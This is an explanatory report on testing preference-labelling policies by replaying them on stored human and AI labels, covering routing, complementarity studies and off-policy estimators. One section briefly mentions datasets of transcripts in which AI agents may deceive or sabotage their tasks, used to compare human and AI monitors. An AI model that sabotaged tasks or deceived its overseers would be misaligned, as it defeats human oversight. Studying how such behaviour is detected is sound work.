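# Testing preference-labelling policies on labels already collected

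## What is a preference-labelling policy, and why test it on old labels?

Developers train language models partly on comparisons. A labeller reads two answers to the same prompt and marks the better one, and training shifts the model towards answers like the marked ones. The labeller used to be a paid person but is now often another AI model, which costs far less per label and agrees with people much of the time, but not always.

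A *preference-labelling policy* is the rule that decides which pairs of answers get a label, whether a person or an AI gives it, and how many labels each pair receives. A team can test the rule live by hiring annotators and sending them the pairs the rule selects. It can also *replay* the rule on old data by taking pairs that people have already labelled, hiding the labels, and revealing a stored one each time the rule calls for it. Replay needs no new labels, so a team can run it thousands of times. Whether the result would hold up live depends on what the team measures and which labels the old data contain.

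In this report, "policy" always means the labelling rule, and *trained model* means the language model. Papers on reinforcement learning use "policy" for the language model.

### Preference pairs and what they train

A *preference pair* is a prompt $x$ with two answers, one of which a labeller has marked as better. Most work on such pairs assumes the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for the outcomes of paired comparisons. It gives every answer a hidden score $r(x,y)$ and makes the chance that one answer beats the other depend on the two scores:

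$$P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big)$$

where $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$. Equal scores give a coin toss, a lead of 1 gives a 73% chance of winning, and a lead of 3 gives about 95%. Only the difference between the scores matters. It also follows that labels on close pairs will flip from one labeller to the next without anybody having made a mistake, and a dataset with one label per pair has recorded a single toss of that coin.

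Developers train a *reward model* to output the score. Training minimises the average of $-\log\sigma(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l))$, where $y_w$ is the winning answer and $y_l$ the losing one. This finds the scores that make the recorded labels most probable. Developers then use the reward model in place of human judgement, most often in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), where the language model being trained writes answers, receives a score for each and learns to write answers that score higher.

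Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does not need a separate reward model. In *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues showed that the score can be computed from the language model's own probabilities, as $\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$. This is the log of the ratio between an answer's probability under the model $\pi$ and its probability under a frozen reference copy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, multiplied by a constant $\beta$. Training uses this score in the same loss, and so directly raises the probability of winners relative to losers.

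It matters which model wrote the answers. A pair is *on-policy* if the current version of the model being trained wrote both answers, and *off-policy* if another model or an earlier version did ("policy" here means the model being trained). Stored pairs are nearly always off-policy for a model in training today, and even on-policy pairs become off-policy as the model changes. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, describe how a reward model goes stale during reinforcement learning because the trained model's answers drift away from those the reward model learned from. A bigger archive can't easily fix this. According to Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback*, standard methods would need a dataset that evenly covers the whole space of prompts and answers to reach the best model, and that space grows exponentially with the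 length of the answers.

### Routers, selectors and repeated labels

A labelling policy assigns an action $a_i$ to each pair $i$ in a pool: no label, an AI label, a human label, or several labels. Each action has a cost $c(a_i)$, and the total $\sum_i c(a_i)$ must stay within the *label budget*. Policies differ in which of these actions they can assign.

A *router* decides who labels each pair. An exam board uses routing when it has a machine mark the multiple-choice papers and teachers mark the essays. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) uses a router to choose which preference pairs humans label within a limited budget. An AI labels the rest, and DPO trains on all of them. *The Differential Reasoning Router* (2026) deals with product annotation at an e-commerce company, not preference pairs. It adds a middle option between a quick AI label and human review, in which an AI labels the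 item after step-by-step reasoning.

A *selector* decides which pairs get labelled. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) requests labels for near-ties, where the outcome is hardest to predict, much as an examiner with time to re-read fifty scripts would take the ones nearest the pass mark. Under Bradley-Terry, near-ties also have the noisiest labels, so they are not obviously the best pairs to label. *Reviving The Classics* (2025) compares eight scoring rules for choosing pairs, on two datasets and three language models.

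A rule for *repeated labels* decides how many labels to buy for each pair, as a university does when two people mark a dissertation and a third reads it if they disagree. Each extra label on one pair uses money that could have bought a first label on another. In *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026), a study of regression with human and AI judgments, a budget of 250 judgments covers 250 items with one judgment each or 50 items with five. *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026) measures this trade-off for emotion labels. On one of its datasets, the first additional label on an item cut a standard measure of prediction error by 0.583 and the second by 0.221, and spreading the labels over more items did better in all 15 budget settings (significantly in 14). People disagree about emotions and about chatbot answers for different reasons, so these figures may not carry over to preference pairs, and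 the paper presents them as specific to its datasets.

Working systems tend to mix these kinds. *JABER* (2026) describes QUORUM, which splits one fixed budget between human and AI annotators and allows several judgments per item. In *CoAct* (2026), the trained model writes new answers each round, and the policy sends the most useful pairs to an outside labeller (the "oracle"). The model also builds pairs that it labels itself.

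The pipeline in *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) combines a selector, a router and a rule for repeated labels in one loop, and runs it at scale. It starts from a set of pairs that people have checked under a strict protocol. In each of eight rounds, a reward model trained on AI labels predicts the human-checked ones. The pipeline then fetches similar pairs from the unchecked pool, with more for the pairs where the reward model is weaker: up to eight for each pair it gets wrong, and $\lceil 8(1-p)\rceil$ for each pair it predicts correctly with confidence $p$, so three at 70% and one at 90%. A group of AI models labels the fetched pairs, with similar human-labelled examples in the prompt, and the pipeline pools their votes.

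### Why a live comparison costs so much

None of these methods is certain to help. *On the Limitations of Simulating Active Learning* (Margatina and Aletras, 2023) lists several studies in which elaborate selectors failed to beat random choice. When Lee and colleagues trained a reward model on human and AI labels together, the resulting summaries did no better than those from human labels alone. So researchers have to compare a new policy with a simple baseline, and preferably with a few other policies too, and the costs of these comparisons add up.

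Two policies with the same budget will request labels for different pairs, so the labels a team buys for one are useful to the other only where the requests overlap. Often the team cannot list the requests in advance, because the policy retrains a model after every batch and uses it to choose the next one. Each policy therefore needs its own rounds of annotation, with annotators available between rounds, and its own training run at the end. Margatina and Aletras calculate that a modest experiment with five selectors, ten rounds, five random seeds and five datasets requires training 1,250 models. They call such an experiment prohibitive for academic research if real annotators are used in every round.

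Lee and colleagues estimated that comparing two summaries cost $0.67 per human label and $0.06 per AI label at 2023 prices. The human figure excludes the work of training annotators. For *Trust or Escalate* (2024), a study of AI judges, the researchers wrote a qualification test and paid 21 people who passed it $15 an hour to provide three to five opinions on each of 600 chat comparisons.

Suppose a team has 10,000 pairs and wants to try forty policies, each with a budget of 2,500 human labels. Running them all live would take 100,000 labels, or $67,000 at Lee and colleagues' price. Labelling the whole pool once costs $6,700, and the team can then replay all forty policies, and any it thinks of later, without buying more labels.

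Replay also allows far more repetition than a live test could. *Beyond Hard Labels* repeats each of its configurations 2,000 times with different random draws. Doing that live would take half a million judgments even at its smallest budget. Within each repetition, the methods share the same items and the same human answers, so the random draw cannot give one of them an advantage.

### Label accuracy, reward-model accuracy and the quality of the trained model

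Testers can stop at any of three stages when they evaluate a labelling policy. They can measure only the accuracy of the labels, which is how often they match a *reference label*, the one the testers treat as correct. They can go on to train a reward model on the labels and measure how often it ranks held-out pairs correctly. Or they can train a language model and ask people whether its answers are good.

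These three outcomes did not move together in a small experiment by Lee and colleagues. They trained two summarisation models that differed only in the prompt for the AI labeller (Google's PaLM 2, now an old model) and measured all three outcomes.

| Prompt for the AI labeller | AI labels that match human labels | Accuracy of the reward model | Wins when people compare the two trained models |
|---|---|---|---|
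| Short | 76.1% | 77.9% | 41% |
| Detailed, with reasoning | 78.0% | 74.2% | 59% |

Someone choosing between the prompts by label accuracy alone would have picked the better one, but going by the reward models alone would have led them to the worse one. Part of the gap in the last column comes from the length of the summaries, and correcting for length shrinks it to 45% against 55%. Two trained models are also far too few to establish a general rule, as Lee and colleagues warn.

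Their other comparisons are at least as awkward, though. For summaries, reward models trained on human labels were more accurate than those trained on AI labels (79.3% to 74.2%), yet people liked the two resulting summarisers equally. For harmless replies, the human-label reward model was again more accurate (72.1% to 69.7%), but the model trained on AI labels gave harmless replies 88% of the time, against 76% for the model trained on human labels. When a much smaller AI did the labelling, agreement with people on summaries fell from 78.0% to 62.7%. The share of people who preferred the result to an untuned baseline fell only from 71% to 68%, a difference that was not statistically significant.

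Reward-model accuracy can mislead because it counts only the order of the scores. A reward model may rank every pair correctly but score the better answer only slightly higher, which gives the model being trained hardly any signal about how to change. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that reinforcement learning must be slow when the scores barely vary across the answers that the model being trained is likely to write. They also proved that a perfectly accurate reward model can therefore train a model more slowly than a very inaccurate one. This second proof uses a simplified model in which every possible answer has its own adjustable parameter, but experiments on language models with up to 8 billion parameters supported the same conclusion.

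The choice of test pairs and of the model being trained also matters. Liu and colleagues compared 31 open reward models and found that a rise in score from about 80 to over 90 on one popular benchmark did not reliably bring gains on seven newer ones. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) evaluated more than 100 reward models. Accuracy on their benchmark correlated closely with success at picking the best of several finished answers. It was less predictive of RLHF results, since a high-scoring reward model could do badly if it came from a different family of base models than the model being trained.

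A replay can measure label accuracy directly, because this requires only the stored labels and a reference. Measuring reward-model accuracy requires a training run, but the held-out pairs can come from the same archive. A replay gives the least direct evidence about the quality of the final trained model. It can supply the labels used to train that model, but the model's answers did not exist when the annotators did their work, so somebody has to judge them afresh.

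### What the archive contains

How a replay works depends on what the archive contains when the policy requests a label. There are four situations, and the same archive can fall under different ones for different policies.

In the easiest case, every pair has both a human and an AI label, so whichever labeller a router picks, its label is already in the data. Lee and colleagues created data like this by having PaLM 2 label pairs from public datasets of human preferences. Any team with human labels can do the same, paying only for the AI labels.

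Often, though, each pair has only one label, from one source. When a router in daily use sends a pair to the AI, for example, nobody finds out what a person would have chosen. Archives of purely human labels can have a similar gap. *Whose Gold?* (2026) points out that PRISM, a well-known collection of chatbot conversations, has one participant per conversation, so a rule that requests a second opinion can't get one. Another dataset, HelpSteer2, keeps only combined scores and doesn't record who gave them. Preference data that preserve each annotator's own label are scarce.

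Researchers usually test selectors by taking a fully labelled dataset and treating it as unlabelled. Margatina and Aletras describe this as the standard way to simulate labelling. The selector can then get a label for any pair in the pool, but the pool contains only pairs that somebody once thought worth labelling.

Finally, there may be no stored label. This happens whenever the trained model writes new answers during the test. In *ActiveDPO* (2025), the updated model writes new answers in every round, and the original human labels do not cover them. To avoid paying annotators each time, the researchers trained a reward model on the old human labels and used it to label the new pairs. The test then depends on this *simulated labeller*, and any systematic error in the reward model also appears in the labels.

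## How is a router tested when every item has both a human and an AI label?

When an archive holds both a human and an AI label for every item, replaying a router takes five steps:

1. For each item, store the human label, the AI label, the AI's confidence and a reference label from a third source, such as a panel of experts.
2. Hide the human labels and the reference labels. The router may use only what it would have in live use, which is the item itself and, if the AI labels everything first, the AI's label and confidence.
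3. Let the router assign each item to a person or the AI, and reveal the label it asks for.
4. Compare the resulting mixture of labels with the reference labels.
5. Repeat with other budgets, and plot accuracy against the share of items that people labelled.

The reference labels have to come from somebody other than the people in the pool. Otherwise the human labels are correct by definition, and the best router sends every item to people.

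A common router sends an item to a person whenever the AI's confidence is at or below a threshold $T$. Raising $T$ sends more items to people, so one pass through the thresholds traces the whole curve from AI labels only to human labels only.

The scoring is simple enough to write down. Let $A_i$ be 1 if the AI's label for item $i$ matches the reference and 0 if it doesn't, let $H_i$ be the same for the human label, and let $d_i$ be 1 if the router sends the item to a person. The accuracy of the mixture over $n$ items is

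$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \big[(1-d_i)A_i + d_iH_i\big] \;=\; \bar{A} + \frac{1}{n}\sum_i d_i\,(H_i - A_i)$$

where $\bar{A}$ is the accuracy of the AI alone. The second term is the gain from routing. It goes up when the router sends an item to a person who is right where the AI is wrong, and down when the person is wrong where the AI is right. If both are right or both are wrong, the human label costs money and changes nothing. The gain therefore equals the share of items sent to people, multiplied by the difference between human and AI accuracy on those items.

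A router that sends items to people at random is a useful baseline. Its expected accuracy lies on the straight line between the AI's accuracy, at a human share of zero, and people's accuracy, at a human share of one. A good router's curve should lie above that line. If the AI is the better labeller overall, the line slopes downwards, and the router also has to beat the AI alone, which needs no human labels.

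### Adding AI labels to a human-labelled set

At Lee and colleagues' price, a team could add AI labels to a pool of 10,000 human-labelled pairs for $600. When a better model comes out, the team can relabel the pool with it and rerun every replay, keeping the expensive human labels.

The human and AI labellers should be answering the same question. Liu and colleagues gave their AI labellers the same guideline as their human annotators, removing only the sentences about using language models and, for models that couldn't browse, those about searching the web.

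### A fact-checking test in which routing helped

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) compared human and AI judgements of whether sentences written by Google's chatbot were factually accurate. The items were single sentences rather than preference pairs, but each ended up labelled either accurate or inaccurate, so the labels were binary, as they are for preference pairs.

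Each of 1,918 sentences had three labels. The reference label was the majority verdict of three raters specially trained in fact-checking. The human label was the majority verdict from an average of 5.5 crowdworker ratings per sentence. The crowdworkers could search the web but saw no AI output. The AI label came from a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro that Google DeepMind had trained to look up evidence. The researchers ran it 50 times on each sentence, threw out badly formatted answers and took the most common verdict. The AI's confidence was the share of the remaining answers that gave this verdict, so it ranged from 0.5 to 1.

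The AI was right on 87.7% of the sentences and the human majority on 80.6%. (An appendix gives 84.7% for the human majority, still below the AI.) Because crowdworkers had rated every sentence, the researchers could test every threshold afterwards. They found a range of thresholds below 0.74 at which routing was more accurate than the AI alone.

At a threshold of 0.62, the router sends 280 sentences to people. On those sentences the AI was right 60.5% of the time and the human majority 71.3%, so the gain is

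$$\frac{280}{1918}\times(0.713-0.605)\;\approx\;0.146\times0.108\;\approx\;0.016$$

or 1.6 points, which takes the mixture from 87.7% to 89.3%. In sentences, that is a net improvement of about 30. Sending 280 random sentences to people would have lowered accuracy to about 86.7%. The improvement over the AI alone was statistically significant (p = 0.012), although the researchers picked 0.62 using the same sentences they scored, so the figure is probably a little generous.

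The router sent only 15% of the sentences to people, but each human label was a majority vote over an average of 5.5 ratings, so these labels took about 1,540 ratings. A plot for someone with a fixed budget should therefore have ratings or dollars on the horizontal axis.

Routing worked here because the AI's accuracy fell steeply as its confidence fell, while people's accuracy fell much less. In a later wave of ratings, individual crowdworkers were right 61.5% of the time on low-confidence sentences that the AI got wrong, only about ten points less than on those it got right.

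### The ceiling of a perfect router

With both labels and a reference in hand, a team can also calculate how well the best conceivable router would do. A perfect router sends an item to a person exactly when the person is right and the AI is wrong. Its accuracy is therefore

$$P(A=1) + P(H=1,\,A=0)$$

Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, call the second term the *opportunity*, which is the share of items on which the person is right and the AI wrong. They call the share on which the AI is right and the person wrong the *risk*. A perfect router beats the AI by the opportunity and beats people by the risk, so it beats the better of the two by the smaller of these amounts. Computing the ceiling takes a few lines of code, and if it is barely above the AI's accuracy, the router isn't worth building.

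For preference pairs without ties, the disagreement rate limits how far a router can beat the better of the two labellers. There are only two possible labels, so whenever the person and the AI disagree, one of them matches the reference. Opportunity and risk therefore add up to the disagreement rate, and the smaller of them can't be more than half of it. In Lee and colleagues' work on summaries, the AI labels matched the human labels on 78% of pairs, so no router could have beaten the better labeller by more than 11 percentage points, whatever the true answers were.

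A high ceiling is weaker evidence than it looks, because a perfect router can gain accuracy even from random labels. Suppose the AI is right on 80% of pairs and we replace the human labels with coin tosses. The coin is right on half of the pairs that the AI gets wrong, so a router that uses the coin on exactly those pairs reaches 90%. No real router could do this. Human labels on near-ties are close to coin tosses, so a pool with many near-ties will have a high ceiling that is mostly unattainable.

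### A broader test in which routing barely helped

A test from May 2026 was much broader, and its results were much worse. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, collected answers from crowdworkers and from OpenAI's GPT-5-mini on 1,886 items from nine sources, including science exams, questions about long stories, factual lookups and transcripts in which an AI might be deceiving somebody. They left one source out of the routing tests because the AI was right on 98.3% of it. They used 40% of the remaining items to set the thresholds and scored the routers on the other 952.

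On those 952 items, the AI was right 68.9% of the time and the human majority 49.9%. The best mixture of the two reached 69.3%. The gain of 0.4 points over the AI alone amounts to four items, three factual lookups and one science question. The researchers estimated that a study of this size had a 5.4% chance of detecting an effect that small, so the result is compatible with no gain.

People were right and the AI wrong on 8.9% of items. Adding that to the AI's accuracy gives about 77.8%, the most a perfect router could achieve. People could have corrected roughly 85 of the AI's errors, but the best router got only four more items right than the AI alone.

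The AI's lead of 19 points over people equals the risk minus the opportunity, so the risk must have been about 27.9%. Sending a random item to people was therefore three times as likely to lose a correct label as to gain one. The AI's confidence could be useful for routing only if it identified a group of items where sending them to people was more likely to gain a correct label than to lose one.

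It got about as far as even. Xu and colleagues looked separately at 122 test items on which the AI was least confident for their dataset. From the accuracies they report, one can work out who was right on each:

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Human majority right** | 24 | 19 |
| **Human majority wrong** | 22 | 57 |

Sending all 122 items to people instead of the AI would have corrected 19 labels and made 22 correct ones wrong. On nearly half of the items, the human and AI labels were both wrong, so it made no difference who answered.

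GPT-5-mini may also have been trained on some of the items, since most came from public benchmarks. That would make its labels more accurate in the replay than on new items, leaving fewer errors for people to correct. The same can happen whenever a team adds AI labels to a well-known public dataset.

### Why the AI's confidence missed the items people could fix

A router needs confidence that *discriminates*, meaning that it is higher on right answers than on wrong ones. Confidence can be well *calibrated* without doing this. Calibrated means, for example, that the AI is right on about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence. An AI that is right on 70% of all items and reports 70% confidence every time is perfectly calibrated, but no threshold can separate its right answers from its wrong ones. Discrimination is usually measured by the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right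 answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

On the deception transcripts, Xu and colleagues tried 19 ways of measuring the AI's confidence and 20 recalibrated versions, and every one had an AUROC of about 0.5. Recalibrating can't fix this because it changes the scores' values but not their order, which was no better than chance.

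This was unfortunate because people could have corrected some of the AI's labels on these items. In one of the three deception datasets, which contains records of AI agents that may be sabotaging their task, people and the AI disagreed on about 60% of transcripts. The label was a yes or no answer to whether the agent's behaviour was suspicious, so one of them was right in each disagreement. People tended to catch behaviour that resembled everyday fraud, while the AI was better at noticing wrong amounts buried in routine steps. A router that could tell these cases apart might have done well, but the AI was as confident when it was wrong as when it was right.

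On a mixed set of 191 items from all eight datasets, confidence did much better, with an AUROC as high as 0.81. But items that were hard for the AI were usually hard for people too. On the low-confidence items (122 in all) that the AI got wrong, individual participants were right only 19.3% of the time. The fact-checking study's figure was more than three times as high, at 61.5%, though part of the difference comes from the format. Someone guessing between "accurate" and "inaccurate" is right half the time, whereas many of the later study's questions had up to eleven options or asked for an answer in the participant's own words.

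The factual lookups are the closest match to the DeepMind task, and they show a similar pattern. Of the 20 low-confidence lookups in the test set, the human majority got nine right and the AI six. Routing raised accuracy across all lookups from 86.7% to 88.3%. The gain is only three items, but it suggests that the kind of task explains much of the difference in results.

The two rules that reached 69.3% both use the person's confidence in their answer, which the person can report only after giving that answer. In live use, the team would pay for the label and then sometimes discard it. A replay can hide this expense because the person's confidence is already in the data, so its cost estimate should include every label the router requires, even those it discards. The rule that used only the AI's confidence avoids this expense and reached 69.2%.

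### When routing can pay

Routing helps only if people correctly label a fair number of the items that the AI gets wrong, and if something known in advance can identify those items. The DeepMind study met both conditions. The May 2026 study fell short on both, so it can't show on its own which shortfall mattered more.

Shi and colleagues come closer to separating them. They collected labels on 3,957 items from eight AI safety datasets, and people and the AI were almost equally accurate.

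| | Jain and colleagues | Xu and colleagues | Shi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 87.7% | 68.9% | 65.3% |
| Human majority | 80.6% | 49.9% | 62.5% |
| Only people right (opportunity) | not reported | 8.9% | 12.7% |
| Only the AI right (risk) | not reported | 27.9% | 15.5% |
| Perfect router | not reported | 77.8% | 78.0% |
| Routers tested | 89.3% | 69.3% (best) | 0.3 points below the better labeller, on average |

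The AI in the last column is Anthropic's Sonnet. People could have corrected more than a third of Sonnet's errors, and sending them a random item was only slightly more likely to hurt than to help. People also complemented Sonnet better than a second AI did. The correlation between human errors and Sonnet's was 0.41, compared with 0.60 between Sonnet's and those of Google's Gemini.

The routers still failed to use this. The researchers tested 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure, calibration method and pair of labellers. Even with the best routing rule for each combination picked in hindsight, the mixtures averaged 0.3 points below the better single labeller. Half of the combinations used people who had worked with AI help, which made them less likely to correct the AI's errors, so the average may understate how well routing works with unassisted people. The ceiling is probably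 inflated too, since the researchers chose datasets on which a screening model scored below 70%, but the routers still had plenty of AI errors they could have sent to people to correct.

Confidence wasn't useless here either. Sonnet's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.73. But this measures how well it separates the AI's right answers from its wrong ones, and a router needs to know where a person would do better. For an item $x$, it should ask for a human label when

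$$P(H=1\mid x) > P(A=1\mid x)$$

and the AI's confidence is an estimate of the right-hand side only. If hard items lower both sides equally, low confidence is no reason to call in a person. One of the rules that Shi and colleagues tested did estimate both sides, with a separate prediction of whether each labeller would be right. It can't have done better on average than the best rules picked with hindsight, so estimating the human side is evidently hard as well.

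None of these three studies routed preference pairs, but a small check in *Don't Count the Edits, Judge by the Outcome Alone* (2026), a paper on correcting grammar, gives some idea of what to expect. Three AI judges compared candidate corrections, and four people then labelled 50 pairs on which the judges had been unanimous and 50 on which they had split two to one. Where the people reached a consensus, it matched the AI majority on 77.4% of the unanimous pairs and 57.9% of the split ones. A split vote therefore gives some indication of where AI labels differ from human ones. But the four people also agreed with one another less often on the split pairs, so a single human label would be less reliable on the pairs that a router would send to people.

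A team with both labels on its own pairs can check for this before building a router. It can plot each labeller's accuracy against the AI's confidence, using as many human labels per pair as it could afford in live use. A confidence threshold helps only if people are more accurate than the AI on the pairs where the AI is least confident. If the AI is more accurate at every confidence level, routing by its confidence will make the labels worse.

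## What can be learnt when each past pair has a label from only one source?

A router in daily use leaves behind a log in which each pair has either a human label or an AI label. Even if experts later supply a reference label for every pair, the team can check only the label it has. Statisticians describe this with *potential outcomes*. Pair $i$ has two of them, the $H_i$ and $A_i$ used above to score the human and AI labels. With $d_i$ again marking the pairs that went to a person, the log contains only

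$$r_i = d_iH_i + (1-d_i)A_i$$

The effect of asking a person instead of the AI is $H_i-A_i$, and for every pair in the log one of the two terms is missing.

Comparing the sources' average accuracy doesn't solve this problem. Suppose people were right on 70% of the pairs they labelled and the AI on 90% of the pairs it labelled. People could still be more accurate than the AI on every kind of pair if the old router sent them the hard ones. *Causal LLM Routing* (2025), which studies routers that choose between language models, calls this distortion *treatment bias*. It also explains that researchers use such logs anyway because ordinary use produces them in bulk, whereas getting every model's answer to every query is expensive.

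How the old router chose a label source for each pair mainly determines what a team can learn from the log. The easiest log to use is one where the router chose at random.

### Replaying a log made at random

Li, Chu and colleagues (2011), in *Unbiased Offline Evaluation of Contextual-bandit-based News Article Recommendation Algorithms*, worked on the choice of news stories for Yahoo!'s front page. Their log recorded whether each visitor clicked on the story shown, but not whether the visitor would have clicked on a different one. Applied to labelling, their replay method is:

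1. Start the new policy with an empty history.
2. Take the next pair from the log, hide its label and let the policy choose a labeller.
3. If the policy chooses the labeller in the log, reveal the label, add the pair to the history and let the policy learn from it.
4. If the policy chooses a different labeller, throw the pair away and leave the policy exactly as it was.
5. Stop after $T$ kept pairs and report the average result.

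The theorem behind the method assumes that the pairs are independent draws from one distribution and that the old router chose uniformly at random among $K$ labellers. Any history of $T$ kept pairs then has the same probability in the replay as in a live run of length $T$, for every policy, including one that learns during the run.

The policy chooses a labeller for each pair without seeing which one was randomly assigned when the data were collected. The two match with probability $1/K$, whether the pair is easy or hard and whatever the policy has learnt so far, so discarding the mismatches removes pairs at random. The next kept pair is therefore a fresh draw from the same distribution, with a label from the labeller the policy chose, as in a live run. The same argument applies to each later kept pair, up to $T$.

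Replaying the log fails if the arriving pairs depend on what the policy has learnt. When the trained model writes new answers after each update, a live run would have produced different pairs from those in the log. *The Replay Gap* (2026) describes the same failure in AI agents that switch between language models, where a switch changes what comes after it.

With $K$ labellers, an exact replay needs $KT$ logged pairs on average to keep $T$, so a log of 10,000 pairs with two labellers gives a run of about 5,000. For a fixed policy, the shorter run only makes the estimate less precise. For a policy that learns, the replay also measures performance after 5,000 pairs instead of 10,000, so a policy that starts badly and improves late will look worse than it is. *Improving offline evaluation of contextual bandit algorithms via bootstrapping techniques* (2014) calls this *time acceleration* and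 suggests that it probably explains why a simple algorithm that ignored all information about the visitor won a competition on Yahoo! data. The label budget has to shrink with the run too, or the policy will have twice as much money per pair as it would in live use.

A single run of an exact replay can still give a misleading score. Li and colleagues give the example of an algorithm that looks at its first case and then makes the same choice for ever, which is always right if the first case was of one type and always wrong if it was of the other. Its expected score is 50%, but every run scores 0% or 100%, however long the log. Averaging over several runs fixes this. The results of ordinary learning algorithms vary much less between runs. The researchers ran three of them 100 times each on random halves of a log of over 4 million visits, and the standard deviation of the results was at most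 about 2.4% of the mean.

### How the replay compared with live traffic

Li and colleagues used Yahoo! data to check replay directly against live results. For ten days in November 2009, the site showed one group of visitors random stories, which produced about 40 million logged events. There were about 20 stories to choose from at any moment, so a replay kept roughly one event in 20. Over the same days, a separate group saw whichever story an algorithm estimated to be the most popular, with estimates updated every five minutes. When that algorithm's choices were replayed on the random log, the click rates were very close to the live ones, both for individual stories and for each day as a whole.

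To get them to match, the researchers counted repeated views of a story as one, because people in the live group often saw the same story several times, which probably made them less likely to click.

They then tested algorithms that update as clicks come in. Here Yahoo! had business rules that the log did not record, such as a requirement to show a certain story at a certain time, and these changed the live click rates. The researchers therefore divided each algorithm's replayed click rate by its live rate for each day. If the rules affected all algorithms alike, any two algorithms would have the same ratio on a given day, and a plot of one's ratios against the other's would have a slope of 1. The slope was 1.019 for two simple algorithms over 16 days, and 1.113 over 18 days when one of the two was a more complicated algorithm that personalised its choices.

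Li and colleagues conclude that replay can reliably compare algorithms even when it gets their absolute level wrong. That seems fair for large differences, but with a slope of 1.113, replay could put two policies in the wrong order if they are within about a tenth of each other. Also, the live algorithms learned from the random group's clicks, so this part of the test is weaker evidence about a policy that learns only from its own choices.

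### Logs with few human labels

Few teams would send half of their pairs to people at random. Suppose a team has 10,000 pairs and sent a random 5% of them to people, so the log has 500 human labels and 9,500 AI labels. A new router would send 2,000 pairs to people and 8,000 to the AI. The log has human labels for only about 100 of those 2,000 pairs, and AI labels for about 7,600 of the 8,000.

If the team takes a plain average over the 7,700 matches, people supply 1.3% of the labels in the test but would supply 20% in live use. Suppose people are right on 80% of the pairs that the router sends them, and the AI is right on 60% of those pairs and 90% of the rest. The router's true accuracy is then 88%, and the AI alone would score 84%, but the plain average over the matches is 89.9%.

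The problem is worse if people are no more accurate than the AI on the pairs they get. If both are right on only 60% of those pairs, routing gains nothing and the true accuracy is 84%. The plain average is still 89.6%, because most of the hard pairs have dropped out of the test, so the team would report a gain of more than five points.

*Inverse-propensity weighting* corrects the proportions. Let $m_i$ be 1 if the new policy's choice matches the log and 0 if it doesn't, and let $p_i$ be the probability with which the old router made its logged choice. The estimate of the new policy's accuracy is

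$$\hat V_{\text{IPS}}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \frac{m_i}{p_i}\,r_i$$

Each human match counts 20 times (1/0.05), because it also represents 19 similar pairs that went to the AI, while each AI match counts about 1.05 times (1/0.95).

| | Pairs the new router sends to people | Pairs it sends to the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs in the pool | 2,000 | 8,000 |
| Matches in the log | 100 | 7,600 |
| Weight of each match | 20 | 1.05 |
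| Matches after weighting | 2,000 | 8,000 |
| Correct labels after weighting | 1,600 | 7,200 |

The correct labels add up to 8,800 out of 10,000, which is the true 88%.

Weighting requires *overlap*, meaning that every choice the new policy can make must have had a non-zero chance in the log. The team must also know that chance or be able to estimate it well. Overlap is easy to arrange for a router, which has only two or three choices. But *The Replay Gap* points out that an agent's possible actions include any text it could write, most of which the old agent would almost never have produced.

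Overlap keeps the estimate right on average, but a single estimate can still be far off. In the example, all the information about the human side comes from 100 labels, each counted 20 times. The standard error is about 1.8 percentage points, compared with 0.3 for a live run on all 10,000 pairs, so the log is about as informative as a live run on 330 pairs. If the old router had sent only 1% of pairs to people, there would be about 20 human matches, each with a weight of 100.

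### Filling the gaps with predictions

A team can also predict the missing results, which is called the *direct method*. The team trains a model on part of the log to estimate how likely a given labeller is to be right on a given pair, then averages the predictions for the labellers that the new policy chooses. The estimate has low variance because the method doesn't multiply any result by 20, but any systematic error in the predictions carries over into the estimate.

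The *doubly robust* estimator starts from the predictions and uses the matches to correct them:

$$\hat V_{\text{DR}}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_i\left[\hat r_i+\frac{m_i}{p_i}\,(r_i-\hat r_i)\right]$$

Here $\hat r_i$ is the predicted chance that the labeller chosen by the new policy is right. Suppose the model predicts that people have a 70% chance of being right on the 2,000 pairs, but they are actually right 80% of the time. The predictions alone give 1,400 correct labels. The 100 matches are right 80% of the time, ten points above the prediction, and each counts 20 times, so they add $100\times20\times0.1=200$, which brings the total to the correct figure of 1,600.

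The weights now multiply only the errors of the predictions, which are smaller than the results. In the example, this cuts the standard error from about 1.8 points to 0.9, even though the prediction is ten points too low.

The estimate is called doubly robust because it is right on average if either the predictions or the recorded probabilities are right. *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning* (Dudík, Langford and Li, 2011) showed that when both are off, the bias is the average product of the two errors. If the predictions are 10 points too high and the probabilities are off by 10%, the doubly robust estimate is off by about 1 point, while the direct method is off by 10 points. Weighting alone would be off by 8 points for a labeller who is right 80% of the time. The proof assumes that the team fits the prediction model on data it doesn't use for the estimate.

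In a later paper on web search, *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Optimization*, Dudík, Erhan and colleagues (2015) used 1.2 million logged page views to estimate the value of the policy that had produced the log, so they knew the right answer. The direct method's estimate was 21% too high but varied by only 1% across ten test sets, so its spread gave no sign of the error. Weighting was 0.5% too low and the doubly robust estimate 2.6% too low, each with a spread of about 4%. The doubly robust estimate was hardly steadier than plain weighting here, presumably because the predictions were poor. The researchers attribute the doubly robust estimate's small bias to slightly inexact recorded probabilities. In another experiment, on visits to a web portal, the doubly robust estimate reduced the typical error by 13.6% on average.

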